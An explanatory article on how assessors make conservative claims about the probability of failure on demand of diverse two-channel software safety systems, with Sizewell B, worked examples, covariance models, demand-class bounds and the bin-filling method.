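# Conservative reliability claims for diverse two-channel software systems

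## Two-channel safety systems and what a reliability claim says

A diverse two-channel safety system consists of two subsystems of different design, either of which can bring a plant to a safe state without the other. The best-known examples are in nuclear reactors. Before such a system enters service, the plant's operator has to state how likely it is to fail when needed. The operator includes this figure in a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that the plant is safe enough. A regulator then accepts or rejects the safety case.

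A two-channel safety system fails only when both channels fail on the same occasion, and nobody knows in advance how often that will happen. The uncertainty is greater when software runs one or both channels, because software fails through design mistakes, and engineers have no table of failure rates for these. Researchers at City, University of London, have spent decades developing ways to make conservative claims about the reliability of such systems. A conservative bound is a value at least as bad as any consistent with the evidence and the assessor's stated beliefs.

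### Demands, channels and the 1-out-of-2 arrangement

A reactor protection system compares measurements from the plant with fixed limits. Welbourne explains in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that when a measurement crosses its limit, the equipment votes for a trip, which drops the control rods into the core and starts up pumps and valves to limit the consequences of the fault. For nearly all of its life, the system only monitors the plant. An occasion when it has to act is called a demand.

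A demand includes all the input values that the system receives on that occasion. For the British reactor Sizewell B, these include the neutron flux in several ranges, the pressure and water level in the pressuriser, the coolant flow rate and the loss of an 11 kV electricity supply (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). Two losses of coolant flow at different power levels are therefore different demands, and a program may handle one and fail on the other. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group for Britain's Health and Safety Commission, points out that a bridge that has carried 10 tonnes will usually carry 8, but software has no simple equivalent of a lighter load.

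Each of the two differently designed subsystems is called a channel. In the example layout in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2002), both channels read sensors, which may measure the same or different physical quantities, and either channel can trigger a shutdown by sending a request to the actuators. Engineers call this a 1-out-of-2 system. Each demand has four possible outcomes: both channels respond, only A does, only B does, or neither does. The plant keeps running when it should stop only if neither channel responds, which is called a coincident failure. This can happen even when the channels' faults are unrelated, if some demand triggers both.

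Failure here means failure to act. A needless shutdown is a different kind of failure with its own requirement, and a 1-out-of-2 system may have more of them than a single channel would, because either channel can cause one.

### Why the channels have to differ

A second copy of a part protects against wear, because it will probably still work when the first breaks. It does not protect against design faults, because both copies contain the same faults and fail on the same demands. The backup therefore needs a different design. Separate teams may write the two programs without communicating directly, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Managers can also force the designs to differ by requiring the teams to use different methods and tools, or by having one channel monitor pressures and the other temperatures.

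Welbourne's round figures show why a second channel can be worth the expense. Many national regulators want the total frequency of all radioactive releases from a plant to stay below about one in a million years. Some faults, such as a loss of feedwater, can occur up to ten times a year, so protection against them must fail no more than about once in ten million demands. Welbourne says the best that can be justified for a single system, however carefully built, is between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000, because human error in its requirements, design, manufacture or operation can disable all its redundant parts together.

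A two-channel system can be much more reliable than either channel alone if the channels fail independently. If channel A fails on one demand in a thousand, and channel B fails on one in a thousand whether or not A fails, the pair fails on one in a million. Probability models and experiments with separately written programs both count against assuming independence, mainly because some demands are harder than others for everyone who has to program for them. Much of the later research is about what an assessor can claim without that assumption.

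### Probability for a deterministic program

Software reliability is expressed as a probability, even though a program that fails on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. In the 1998 report, Littlewood and colleagues attributed the randomness to the sequence of inputs. Nobody can predict the exact state of the reactor at the next demand, and nobody knows which of the untried inputs would expose a fault, because anyone who knew would fix it.

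The frequencies with which demands of each sort occur in real use form the operational profile, a probability distribution over all possible demands. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that a channel fails on a demand drawn at random from that profile. Write Q(x) for the probability of demand x, and let a(x) equal 1 if channel A fails on x and 0 if it succeeds, with b(x) defined likewise for channel B. Then

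pfd of A = Σ Q(x) a(x)

pfd of the pair = Σ Q(x) a(x) b(x)

with both sums running over all demands. The second sum counts only demands on which a(x) and b(x) are both 1.

A pfd therefore applies to a program in a particular use. If operators move the program to another plant, Q changes and so does the pfd, even though the code stays the same. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket failed after software reused from Ariane 4 was exposed to launch conditions that its designers had not provided for. For the same reason, a test supports a claim about the pfd only if the testers choose demands with realistic frequencies and judge every result correctly. The 1998 study group thought neither was easy.

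Two sorts of uncertainty are now in play. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, separate "uncertainty in the world" from "uncertainty about the world", and illustrate the difference with a coin. Someone who knows that a coin is fair still cannot tell how the next toss will fall; that uncertainty is in the world, and no study of the coin removes it. Someone who does not know whether the coin is fair has a further uncertainty, about the world, which many tosses will reduce. For a safety channel, the pfd plays the part of the coin's bias. Whether the next demand makes the channel fail is chance in the world. What the pfd is, 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, is a fixed fact of which the assessor is ignorant to some degree, and testing reduces the ignorance. (The notation 10⁻³ means 1 in 1,000, 10⁻⁴ means 1 in 10,000, and so on.)

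### Three kinds of claim

Nobody knows a pfd exactly, so the statement "the pfd is 10⁻³" is incomplete. In practice it is shorthand for one of three different claims, whose numerical values often differ by a large factor.

A classical confidence bound has the form "we have 99% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³". A channel whose pfd is exactly 10⁻³ survives n demands without failure with probability 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% at about 4,600 demands. A tester who sees that many successes in a row can therefore assert the bound with 99% confidence, meaning that a channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ would fail such a test 99 times out of 100. The 99% is a property of the test, not the probability that the channel is good, and treating it as that probability leads to odd results. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, testers run channel A alone on 100 demands and then the whole pair on 50, and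 see no failures. The confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³ is 9.5% for channel A but only 4.9% for the pair, although a 1-out-of-2 pair can never be less reliable than either of its channels.

A Bayesian probability is a direct statement about the pfd, such as "given my prior beliefs and the evidence, the probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³ is 99%". To make such a statement, the assessor must first write down a prior, which is a probability distribution for the pfd before seeing the evidence. Bayes's theorem then uses the evidence to update the prior to a posterior, the distribution after seeing the evidence.

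Suppose an assessor gives a probability of 0.9 to a channel being well built, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, and 0.1 to it being badly built, with a pfd of 10⁻². The channel then handles 300 test demands without a failure. A well-built channel would do so with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰, or 0.970, and a badly built one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. Multiplying each prior probability by the corresponding probability of passing the test gives 0.873 and 0.0049. Dividing both by their sum, so that they add up to 1, gives the posterior probabilities.

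| Possible pfd | Prior probability | Chance of 300 successes | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.900 | 0.970 | 0.994 |
| 10⁻² | 0.100 | 0.049 | 0.006 |

The 300 tests have raised the probability that the pfd is below 10⁻³ from 90% to 99.4%, but the classical confidence in the same bound from the same tests is only 26%. Both calculations are correct. The Bayesian figure is high mainly because the assessor was already fairly sure of the channel before the tests, and a critic may reasonably ask where the 90% came from.

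The mean pfd is the average of the possible values, each weighted by its probability. In the example it falls from 1.1 × 10⁻³ before the tests to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ after them. The mean is attractive for a plant's risk analysis because it is the assessor's probability that the channel will fail on the next demand, and it combines both sorts of uncertainty in one number. But unlikely bad cases affect it strongly. After the 300 tests, the probability that the channel is badly built is about half a percent, yet that possibility still contributes more than a third of the mean. If the assessor had started from even odds, the same evidence would have given a mean of 5.8 × 10⁻⁴, nearly four times as high.

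Converting a confidence bound on a channel's probability of failure on demand (pfd) into a mean pfd is risky. An assessor who is 99% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻³, and says nothing more, has not ruled out a 1% chance that the channel fails every time. The mean pfd could then be as high as about 1.1 × 10⁻², eleven times the bound. Converting a mean into a confidence bound is safer. A mean pfd of 10⁻⁴ guarantees a probability of at least 90% that the pfd is below 10⁻³, because a chance above 10% of exceeding that value would by itself push the mean above 10⁻⁴.

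Real priors spread over a continuous range of values, and a prior for a pair of channels must also describe how their failures overlap. Even specialists find it hard to state their beliefs in this form. Littlewood and colleagues suggested in 2002 that when an assessor cannot decide between two priors, the only practical option may be to use the one that leads to the more pessimistic conclusion.

### Sizewell B

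Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the Suffolk coast that came online in 1995, motivated much of this research. It has two protection systems, either of which can trip the reactor. The Primary Protection System runs on software that also tests the system's hardware and manages its redundancy, and the code grew to about 100,000 lines. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that a program of that size was free of faults, so the system was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired and does not depend on software. It does far less and is much simpler, and its required pfd was 10⁻⁴.

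Sizewell B differs from the textbook diagram in two respects. First, each system has four redundant channels of its own, two of which must agree before the system acts, according to *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992). "Channel" has a narrower meaning here than in the analysis of diverse pairs, which treats the whole primary system as one channel and the whole secondary system as the other. A design fault common to all four of a system's internal channels defeats their voting. Second, the secondary system covers fewer faults. The energy minister Michael Spicer told Parliament in 1989 that the primary system would protect against all faults and the secondary against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). On that description, the plant has only one channel for the rarest faults.

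Daly and Orme (1992) report in *The reliability of the Sizewell `B´ reactor protection system* that the claim for the two systems was limited by the rates assigned to common mode failures rather than by random component failures. In a common mode failure, one cause disables several redundant parts at once. Welbourne quotes a figure of about 250 person-years for the review, analysis and testing it took to show the regulator that the primary system's software was fit for its task.

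The system will be in service for many more years. It runs on a 1980s digital platform, which Westinghouse has a contract to maintain until the station closes (Dalton, 2015, *Westinghouse Wins Long-Term Maintenance Contract For Key Systems At Sizewell B*). In July 2026 the government and the operator, EDF, agreed terms for keeping the reactor in service until 2055, twenty years beyond its original date (World Nuclear News, 2026, *Sizewell B lifetime extension terms agreed to 2055*).

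### The researchers and their funders

Most of the methods come from the Centre for Software Reliability at City University London, where Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Popov, Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and Andrey Povyakalo worked on diversity over many years. The nuclear industry paid for a large part of this work through a series of projects called DISPO (Diverse Software Project). The Centre's project page, *DISPO*, lists about £900,000 in funding from British Energy and its successor EDF, starting in 1996. The university's account of the research's practical effects, *Design diversity for safety and reliability in software-based systems*, reports over £1 million from the nuclear industry's forum on control and instrumentation and over £2 million more from the public research council EPSRC.

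The main early finding went against the interests of the companies funding the work, which is some evidence that their money did not bias the results. Operators had tried to argue that two channels, each better than 10⁻³, made a pair better than 10⁻⁶. The City group showed that this argument did not hold and was likely to be too optimistic. By the university's own account, regulators then had to ask more of the companies.

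### An invented pair

Suppose a plant has two software channels in a 1-out-of-2 arrangement. Channel A has a pfd of 10⁻⁴ and channel B a pfd of 10⁻³, both for the same operational profile, and the safety case needs a pfd of 10⁻⁶ for the pair. These numbers are realistic, since Sizewell B's two systems had to meet the same two pfds. As Welbourne understood it, the claim for one series of French reactors was about 10⁻⁴ for the main computer system and 10⁻² for a supporting one, which gave 10⁻⁶ for the pair because the two were taken as independent.

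If the channels failed independently, the invented pair would have a pfd of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of its target, so the target allows for some dependence. In a million demands, channel A fails on about 100, and the pair may fail on one. Channel B must therefore succeed on at least 99 of every 100 demands on which A fails, compared with 999 in 1,000 demands in general. The pair meets its target only if B is, on average, no more than ten times as likely to fail on the demands where A fails as on demands in general.

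## What the two channels' own failure rates can and cannot support

Whether the invented pair meets its target depends on how often channel B succeeds when channel A fails. In a million demands, A fails on about 100 and B on about 1,000. The pair fails only when both channels fail on the same demand. This happens about 100 times if B fails every time A does. It may also never happen, because the two sets of failures are few enough to fall on entirely different demands. The pair's pfd is therefore between 0 and 10⁻⁴. The target of 10⁻⁶ is within that range, so the channels' own pfds cannot show whether the pair meets it.

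### The range of possible values

Write pfdA, pfdB and pfdAB for the pfds of channel A, channel B and the pair. For any two channels,

max(0, pfdA + pfdB − 1) ≤ pfdAB ≤ min(pfdA, pfdB)

The pair's pfd can be no higher than the pfd of the better channel. It reaches that limit when the other channel also fails on every demand that the better channel fails on. The lower limit is zero whenever the two pfds add up to no more than 1, as they do for any channels an engineer would consider using. If they add up to more than 1, the channels must fail together on some demands. For example, if one fails on 60% of demands and the other on 70%, both must fail on at least 30%.

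The two pfds alone are not enough to narrow this range, because both ends are possible. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), a paper on the reliability of systems of AI agents, proves this with a construction that also fits the invented pair. Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides the outcome of each demand. If A fails when the number is below 0.0001 and B fails when it is below 0.001, then B fails whenever A does, and the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁴. If B instead fails when the number is between 0.0001 and 0.0011, each channel's pfd is unchanged, but the two never fail together, so the pair's pfd is 0.

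Independence is a single point within the range, which for the invented pair is 10⁻⁷, a thousandth of the worst case. In *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) suggest describing a pair's position in the range by the ratio of its pfd to the product of the channels' pfds. The ratio is 0 if the failures never overlap and 1 under independence. For the invented pair it could be as high as 1,000, but it must be 10 or less to meet the target. Safety engineers and regulators have told Littlewood and Povyakalo that they were, for example, 90% confident that two channels would fail independently. Littlewood and Povyakalo find this unrealistic because it places nearly all of a person's belief on one exact value in a continuous range.

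The channel figures alone support a claim of 10⁻⁴ for the pair, which the operator could have made for channel A without building channel B. Improving B from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ would divide the figure calculated by assuming independence by ten, but the guaranteed figure would stay at 10⁻⁴. To guarantee 10⁻⁶ from the channel figures alone, one channel would need a pfd of 10⁻⁶, and the second channel would then not be needed to meet the target.

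### Four pairs built from equally good channels

Two channels that each have a pfd of 10⁻³ can form pairs of very different quality.

| How the failures overlap | Shared failures per million demands | Chance that B fails when A fails | Pair's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels fail on exactly the same demands | 1,000 | 1 | 10⁻³ |
| Each fails on a tenth of the same hardest 1% of demands, independently within that 1% | 100 | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
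| The channels fail independently | 1 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| The channels never fail on the same demand | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair in the second row fails together a hundred times as often as it would if the channels failed independently. This can happen because both channels tend to fail on the same group of hard demands, even if the two programs have no mistake in common. For example, 10,000 of a million demands might be hard, with each channel failing on 1,000 of those and on none of the others. Among the hard demands, a failure of A makes a failure of B no more likely, so B fails on a tenth of the 1,000 demands that A fails on. That gives 100 joint failures, compared with one if the channels failed independently across all million demands.

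More generally, if both channels fail only within the same fraction h of demands, and fail independently within that fraction, the pair's pfd is pfdA × pfdB / h. For the invented pair, h = 0.1 gives a pfd of 10⁻⁶, which just meets the target, and h = 0.01 gives 10⁻⁵, which is ten times too high. An engineer who says that two channels fail "nearly" independently therefore needs to say what fraction of demands the failures are confined to.

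Testing the channels separately cannot distinguish these pairs. A tester who ran channel A on a million randomly chosen demands and channel B on another million would see about 1,000 failures of each, whichever row of the table described the pair. Longer tests of the same kind would give more accurate values for the two pfds but no information about the overlap. To measure the overlap, the tester has to run both channels on the same demands.

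### The covariance term

A formula separates what the channel figures contribute from what they leave out. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give it for two programs that separate teams develop by methods A and B:

pfdAB = pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

Here θA(x) is the probability that a program developed by method A fails on demand x, and θB(x) is the same probability for method B. Researchers call θ the difficulty function because it is higher for demands on which more of the programs people might write would fail. Averaging θA(x) over the operational profile gives pfdA, the average pfd of the programs that method A could produce. The first term on the right is thus the result we would get if the two channels failed independently.

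The second term, the covariance, measures how far the two methods find the same demands hard:

Cov(θA, θB) = Σ Q(x) [θA(x) − pfdA] [θB(x) − pfdB]

where Q(x) is again the probability of demand x in real use. A demand adds to the sum if it is harder than average for both methods, or easier than average for both. It subtracts from the sum if it is harder than average for one and easier for the other. The term is needed because the two programs fail together on demand x with probability θA(x) θB(x), and the average of a product generally differs from the product of the averages. Even if each team's success on any given demand has no influence on the other's, the pair's failures are therefore dependent whenever the methods have the same weak spots.

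An assessor usually has two finished programs to judge, so an average over programs that could have been written is of little use. The formula still applies with the channels' own failure functions, a(x) and b(x), in place of the difficulty functions, and it then gives the actual pfd of that pair. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* derives the same identity from the failures of two redundant paths.

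In the second row of the table, θ is 0.1 on 1% of demands and 0 on the rest for both channels. The average of θA(x) θB(x) is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10⁻⁴. Subtracting the independence figure of 10⁻⁶ leaves a covariance of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, so nearly all of the pair's pfd comes from a term that cannot be calculated from the channels' own figures. The covariance is 9.99 × 10⁻⁴ for identical failures, 0 for independence and −10⁻⁶ for no overlap. Compared with independence, dependence can therefore remove at most one failure per million demands but can add up to 999. For the invented pair, the covariance could be anything from −10⁻⁷ to just under 10⁻⁴, and the pair meets its target only if the covariance is no more than 9 × 10⁻⁷.

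Choosing a second method for its low covariance with the first can make the pair less reliable, because the second method also affects the first term. Suppose that two programs from method A form the pair in the second row, with a pfd of 10⁻⁴. A very different method B might have no covariance with A, but if its programs failed on 20% of demands, the mixed pair would have a pfd of 2 × 10⁻⁴, twice that of the A pair. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers about this trade-off and add that the figures needed to settle it are usually missing.

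Assessors cannot normally calculate the covariance either, because estimating θA(x) for one demand would take many programs written independently by the same method, and a plant buys only one program. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* assumes that people are unlikely to know more about a software channel than its overall pfd, and shows that knowing how difficulty varies for the other channel can still improve the upper bound.

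### Average gains and particular pairs

In experiments where many people wrote programs to the same specification, the programs failed together more often than independence predicts, although combining them still reduced failures on average. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained the excess in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. If one method produces both programs, the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty function, which is never negative and is zero only if practically every demand is equally hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to different methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. Using different methods can reduce joint failures and might in principle make them rarer than independence predicts.

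None of this can be used to assess a particular pair, because individual pairs differ greatly from the average. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to judging one hardware device by the average reliability of its type. In the best-known experiment, from the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs on a million cases each. Groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but Littlewood and colleagues point out that some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

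*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment and gives results for individual pairs. AI coding agents wrote the programs from the original specification, for a simulated missile-defence decision. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry test, 21 failed on at least one of a million cases, giving 210 pairs to compare. In 121 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs, so a 1-out-of-2 system built from them would have been no better than either program alone. In another 56 pairs, the failures had no positive correlation. One batch of programs for one task therefore included pairs at or near both extremes of the range.

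In this experiment, majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. But one bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the first figure, and voting removes most of its effect because the other two programs outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs from twelve language models on 224 short problems and found that voting among five gave 44% of the improvement that independence would have given. A manager could reasonably use such a percentage to decide whether to pay for a second version, but an assessor could not use it to put a number in a safety case, because it does not show where the pair falls in the table.

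### Multiplying padded channel figures

Some engineers accept that channels may not fail independently but multiply the pfds anyway, after making the figures deliberately pessimistic. Littlewood and Povyakalo encountered this practice when they talked to people involved in licensing a real two-channel protection system that needed a pfd of 10⁻⁶. The engineers claimed 10⁻⁴ for one channel and 10⁻² for the other, the same figures that Welbourne reported for French reactors, but believed that both channels were much better. They also expected a thorough review of the steps taken to make the designs different, so they thought any dependence would be modest. They concluded that the product of the pessimistic figures, 10⁻⁶, was a conservative claim for the pair.

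The reasoning uses pessimism about the channels to offset optimism about a different quantity, the overlap between their failures. It has some appeal because pessimistic inputs often produce pessimistic results. Littlewood and Povyakalo ask how pessimistic the channel claims are, how dependent the failures are, and whether the pessimism is enough to cover the dependence.

A little algebra shows what the answer would require. Suppose that channel A is really better than claimed by a factor kA, and channel B by a factor kB. Let r be the ratio of the pair's true pfd to the product of the channels' true pfds. Then

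pfdAB = 10⁻⁶ × r / (kA × kB)

and the claim of 10⁻⁶ holds only if r is no larger than kA × kB. If both channels are ten times better than claimed, the padding covers any ratio up to 100. The true pfds are then 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, however, and with those values the ratio could be as high as 1,000.

Suppose that channel A's true pfd is 10⁻⁵ and channel B's is 10⁻³, each ten times better than the engineers claimed. Suppose also that an error in the common requirements makes both channels fail on a rare group of demands, whose total probability is 5 × 10⁻⁶. The pair's pfd is then at least 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the engineers claimed 10⁻⁶. If the channels had the same true pfds but failed independently, the pair's pfd would be 10⁻⁸, a hundred times lower than claimed. Tests of the separate channels would look alike in the two cases, so nobody can tell from the channel figures whether being pessimistic about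 each channel has made the claim for the pair conservative.

Improving the channels does not necessarily make the pair more reliable. Testers may remove faults that affect only demands the other channel handles correctly. Each channel's pfd then falls and the padding appears to grow, but the pair still fails on the same demands. The channel figures guarantee the claim only if one channel's true pfd is 10⁻⁶ or less. Channel A would have to be at least a hundred times better than the engineers said, and it would then meet the claim without a second channel.

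Even when the failures are independent, multiplying the channel figures can give the wrong result if those figures are averages over an assessor's uncertainty. Littlewood and Rushby caution that an assessor's beliefs about two channels will not generally be independent. Suppose one supplier built both channels, and the assessor's prior from the earlier example (90% for 10⁻⁴, 10% for 10⁻²) now applies to the two together, so that both are good or both are bad. The mean for each channel is again about 1.1 × 10⁻³, and multiplying the two means gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The correct mean for the pair is 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁴, or about 10⁻⁵, more than eight times as high. The difference comes from covariance between the assessor's beliefs about the channels, since learning that one is bad would imply that the other is too.

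Littlewood and Povyakalo also object that the engineers gave no level of confidence for their 10⁻⁶. A person might be almost certain that both channel figures are pessimistic and still have serious doubts about how much the channels' failures overlap. Common-cause factors and claim limits at least let a regulator see and dispute the allowance for shared failures, whereas padding hides it inside two figures that appear to be about something else. Littlewood and Povyakalo propose that the assessor state, as a probability, how much they doubt that the failures are no worse than independent.

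Operating experience could in principle show how large the overlap tends to be. Several well-known systems with more than one software channel have run for years, and a record of every occasion when one channel failed and another succeeded would be informative. In 2013, Littlewood and Povyakalo knew of no operator that routinely kept such records and had seen no published data of this kind.

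## Tightening the bound with knowledge of the kinds of demand

The range of 0 to 10⁻⁴ for the invented pair applies to an assessor who knows how often each channel fails but not on what kinds of demand. Most assessors know more. Designers sort demands by the plant fault that causes them, such as a broken pipe or a lost grid connection, and testers sort them by the function the program must perform. If channel A fails mainly on one kind of demand and channel B mainly on another, they cannot often fail together. The assessor can then claim a lower pfd for the pair without assuming independence.

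### When both channels have a figure for each class

Popov and Strigini (1998), in *Conceptual Models for the Reliability of Diverse Systems*, considered the specific pair of channels that an assessor has to judge, rather than the average pair. With John May and Silke Kuball, they developed this approach in *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems* (2003). The approach divides all possible demands into non-overlapping classes. The assessor needs to know how often each class occurs in real use and each channel's pfd within it. The classes can be based on the sensor readings or anything else that affects failure, such as whether the plant is in production or under maintenance.

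Write f(i) for the probability that a demand belongs to class i, and a(i) and b(i) for the two channels' pfds within that class. Within any class, the pair fails no more often than the better channel does, so

pfdAB ≤ Σ f(i) × min(a(i), b(i))

This upper bound holds regardless of how the channels' failures depend on each other. It is never higher than the better channel's overall pfd, and it is lower if each channel is better than the other in at least one class.

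For the other end of the range, Littlewood and colleagues propose the figure that would result if the channels failed independently within every class:

Σ f(i) × a(i) × b(i)

A narrow class of demands probably poses similar problems to both design teams, so it is optimistic to assume that the two channels fail independently within that class. A regulator can therefore refuse any claim of a failure probability lower than the one calculated on that assumption. This reasoning rests on a judgement about how people make mistakes, and a particular pair of channels could still have a lower failure probability.

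The table shows how much the classes can matter for the invented pair. It divides a million demands into three classes and gives two possible versions of channel B, both with an overall pfd of 10⁻³.

| Class | Demands | Failures of A | Failures of B if weak on routine demands | Failures of B if weak on rare demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900,000 | 10 | 900 | 100 |
| Uncommon | 90,000 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
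| Rare | 10,000 | 80 | 5 | 800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If B is weak on routine demands, the smaller of the two channels' failure counts in each class is 10, 10 and 5. The pair therefore fails on at most 25 demands in a million, which lowers the guaranteed bound from 10⁻⁴ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the channels failed independently within each class, the pair would fail on 0.06 demands per million. The target of one failure per million lies between these figures, so the assessor still cannot tell whether the pair meets it.

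If B is weak on rare demands, A is the better channel in every class and the upper bound stays at 10⁻⁴, but the lower figure becomes useful. Assuming independence within the rare class, that class alone would give 80 × 800 / 10,000, or 6.4 joint failures per million demands, which is more than six times the target. A regulator who accepts that independence within a class is optimistic can therefore reject the claim of 10⁻⁶ without any test results for the pair. Multiplying the overall pfds would give 0.1 joint failures per million demands for both versions of B.

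The upper bound on the pair's probability of failure is sometimes even lower than the product of the two channels' overall probabilities of failure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, report this result for some operational profiles in published data from a 1991 experiment on fault-tolerant software. An assessor who used data on the classes of demand and assumed nothing about dependence between the channels could therefore claim higher reliability for the pair than one who ignored the classes and assumed independence.

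For example, suppose one channel fails on 10% of one half of demands and on 0.01% of the other half, and the second channel does the reverse. Each has an overall pfd of about 5%, so the product is 2.5 × 10⁻³, while the upper bound is only 10⁻⁴. It is harder for the bound to fall below the product when the channels are good. If every pfd in the example were a thousand times lower, the upper bound would fall a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁷, but the product would fall a millionfold, to 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. Protection systems are much closer to the second case than the first.

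The figures for each class usually come from counting failures in operation or in realistic tests. A tester who saw no failures in a class might estimate the channel's pfd there as zero, which would remove the class from the upper bound. Littlewood and colleagues consider such estimates misleading when failures are few or absent, and point out that a tester can always calculate a confidence bound instead. But if each of six classes has its own 99% confidence bound, the confidence that all six bounds hold may be only 94%.

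Splitting a class into smaller ones can lower the upper bound but never raise it. If every class contained one demand, and each channel either always failed or always succeeded on it, both formulas would give the pair's true pfd. But every new class needs its own test results, so in practice the testing budget limits how finely an assessor can divide the demands.

### When only the hardware has a figure for each class

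Assessors seldom have a separate software pfd for each class of demand. Claims for software usually rest on the quality of its development, its record elsewhere, or tests long enough to support only one overall figure. Hardware is easier to assess by class, because its chance of failure depends mainly on which equipment has to work. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014) use this difference in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* to bound the pfd of a pair with software in only one channel. They give Sizewell B's two protection systems as a real example.

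In this method, two demands belong to the same class if they need the same equipment to work. Engineers calculate a hardware pfd for each class by fault tree analysis, finding the smallest combinations of component failures that would disable the channel and adding up their probabilities. The reactor study that prompted the paper had fewer than 20 classes, and the plant's safety case already contained estimates for them.

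For class i, let y(i) be the pfd of the hardware-only channel. Let h(i) be the pfd of the hardware in the software-based channel, s(i) the pfd of its software, and d(i) the probability that this hardware and software both fail on the same demand. Then

pfd of the pair = Σ f(i) × [h(i) + s(i) − d(i)] × y(i)

The assessor does not know d(i) but can conservatively set it to zero, since this can only make the result worse. The assessor does not know s(i) either, only its average over all demands, Σ f(i) s(i), which is the software's overall pfd. The problem is to find the values of s(i) with this average that give the pair the highest pfd.

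A software failure harms the plant only if the hardware-only channel fails too, so software failures do the most harm in the class of demand where that channel is most likely to fail. The assessor assigns the software's pfd to that class first, until the software-based channel fails on every demand in it. Any remaining pfd goes to the class where the hardware-only channel is next most likely to fail, and so on until none is left. Bishop and colleagues call this bin-filling and prove that no other allocation gives a higher system pfd.

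Their example has six classes and a software pfd of 0.001. The last column below gives each class's contribution to the pair's pfd.

| Class | Share of demands f | Hardware-only channel y | Hardware of software-based channel h | Worst-case software pfd s | Contribution f × (h + s) × y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 0.00009 | 0.008 | 0.005 | 0.995 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
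| 3 | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.0004 | 0.9996 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0001 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0 | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 6 | 0.9 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 | 0 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |

In class 1, the hardware of the software-based channel already fails on 0.006 of demands, so the software can account for at most the other 0.994. Class 1 makes up only 0.00001 of demands, so this uses 0.994 × 0.00001, or 0.00000994, of the available 0.001. Filling class 2 uses another 0.00008955, and filling class 3 uses 0.00089964. That leaves 0.00000087 for class 4, which makes up 0.009 of demands, so the software pfd there is about 0.0001. Nothing is left for classes 5 and 6. The software could also fail on those demands, but failures there would add less to the system pfd.

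The contributions add up to 7.32 × 10⁻⁶, which is the highest possible pfd for the pair. An assessor who ignored the variation between classes and used a software pfd of 0.001 in all six would have calculated 6.80 × 10⁻⁷. The worst case is about 10.8 times as high.

Even so, bin-filling with the classes reduces the guaranteed bound by a factor of 64. Without the classes, the lowest pfd the assessor could guarantee for the pair would be 4.66 × 10⁻⁴, the overall pfd of the hardware-only channel.

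Class 3 contributes 86% of the worst case, although fewer than one demand in a thousand belongs to it. Ordinary testing would provide little evidence about such rare demands, because 4,600 randomly chosen demands, enough for 99% confidence in a pfd below 10⁻³, would include only about five from classes 1 to 3. Tests aimed at the weak classes could achieve more. If the assessor knew that the software failed on no more than 1% of demands in each of classes 1 to 4, the same allocation procedure would give a worst case of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. About 460 consecutive successes in a class would give 99% confidence in that limit for the class.

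The gap between the naive figure and the worst case depends on how much the hardware-only channel's pfd varies between classes of demand. In another example from Bishop and colleagues, that pfd is between 0.005 and 0.009 in every class, and the worst case is 2.88 × 10⁻⁵, only 16% above the naive figure of 2.48 × 10⁻⁵. If the pfd were the same in every class, there would be no gap, because the pair's pfd would not depend on how the software's failures were spread across the classes. Designers who want a pair that is easy to assess therefore have a reason to avoid a hardware-only channel that is excellent on most demands and poor on a few.

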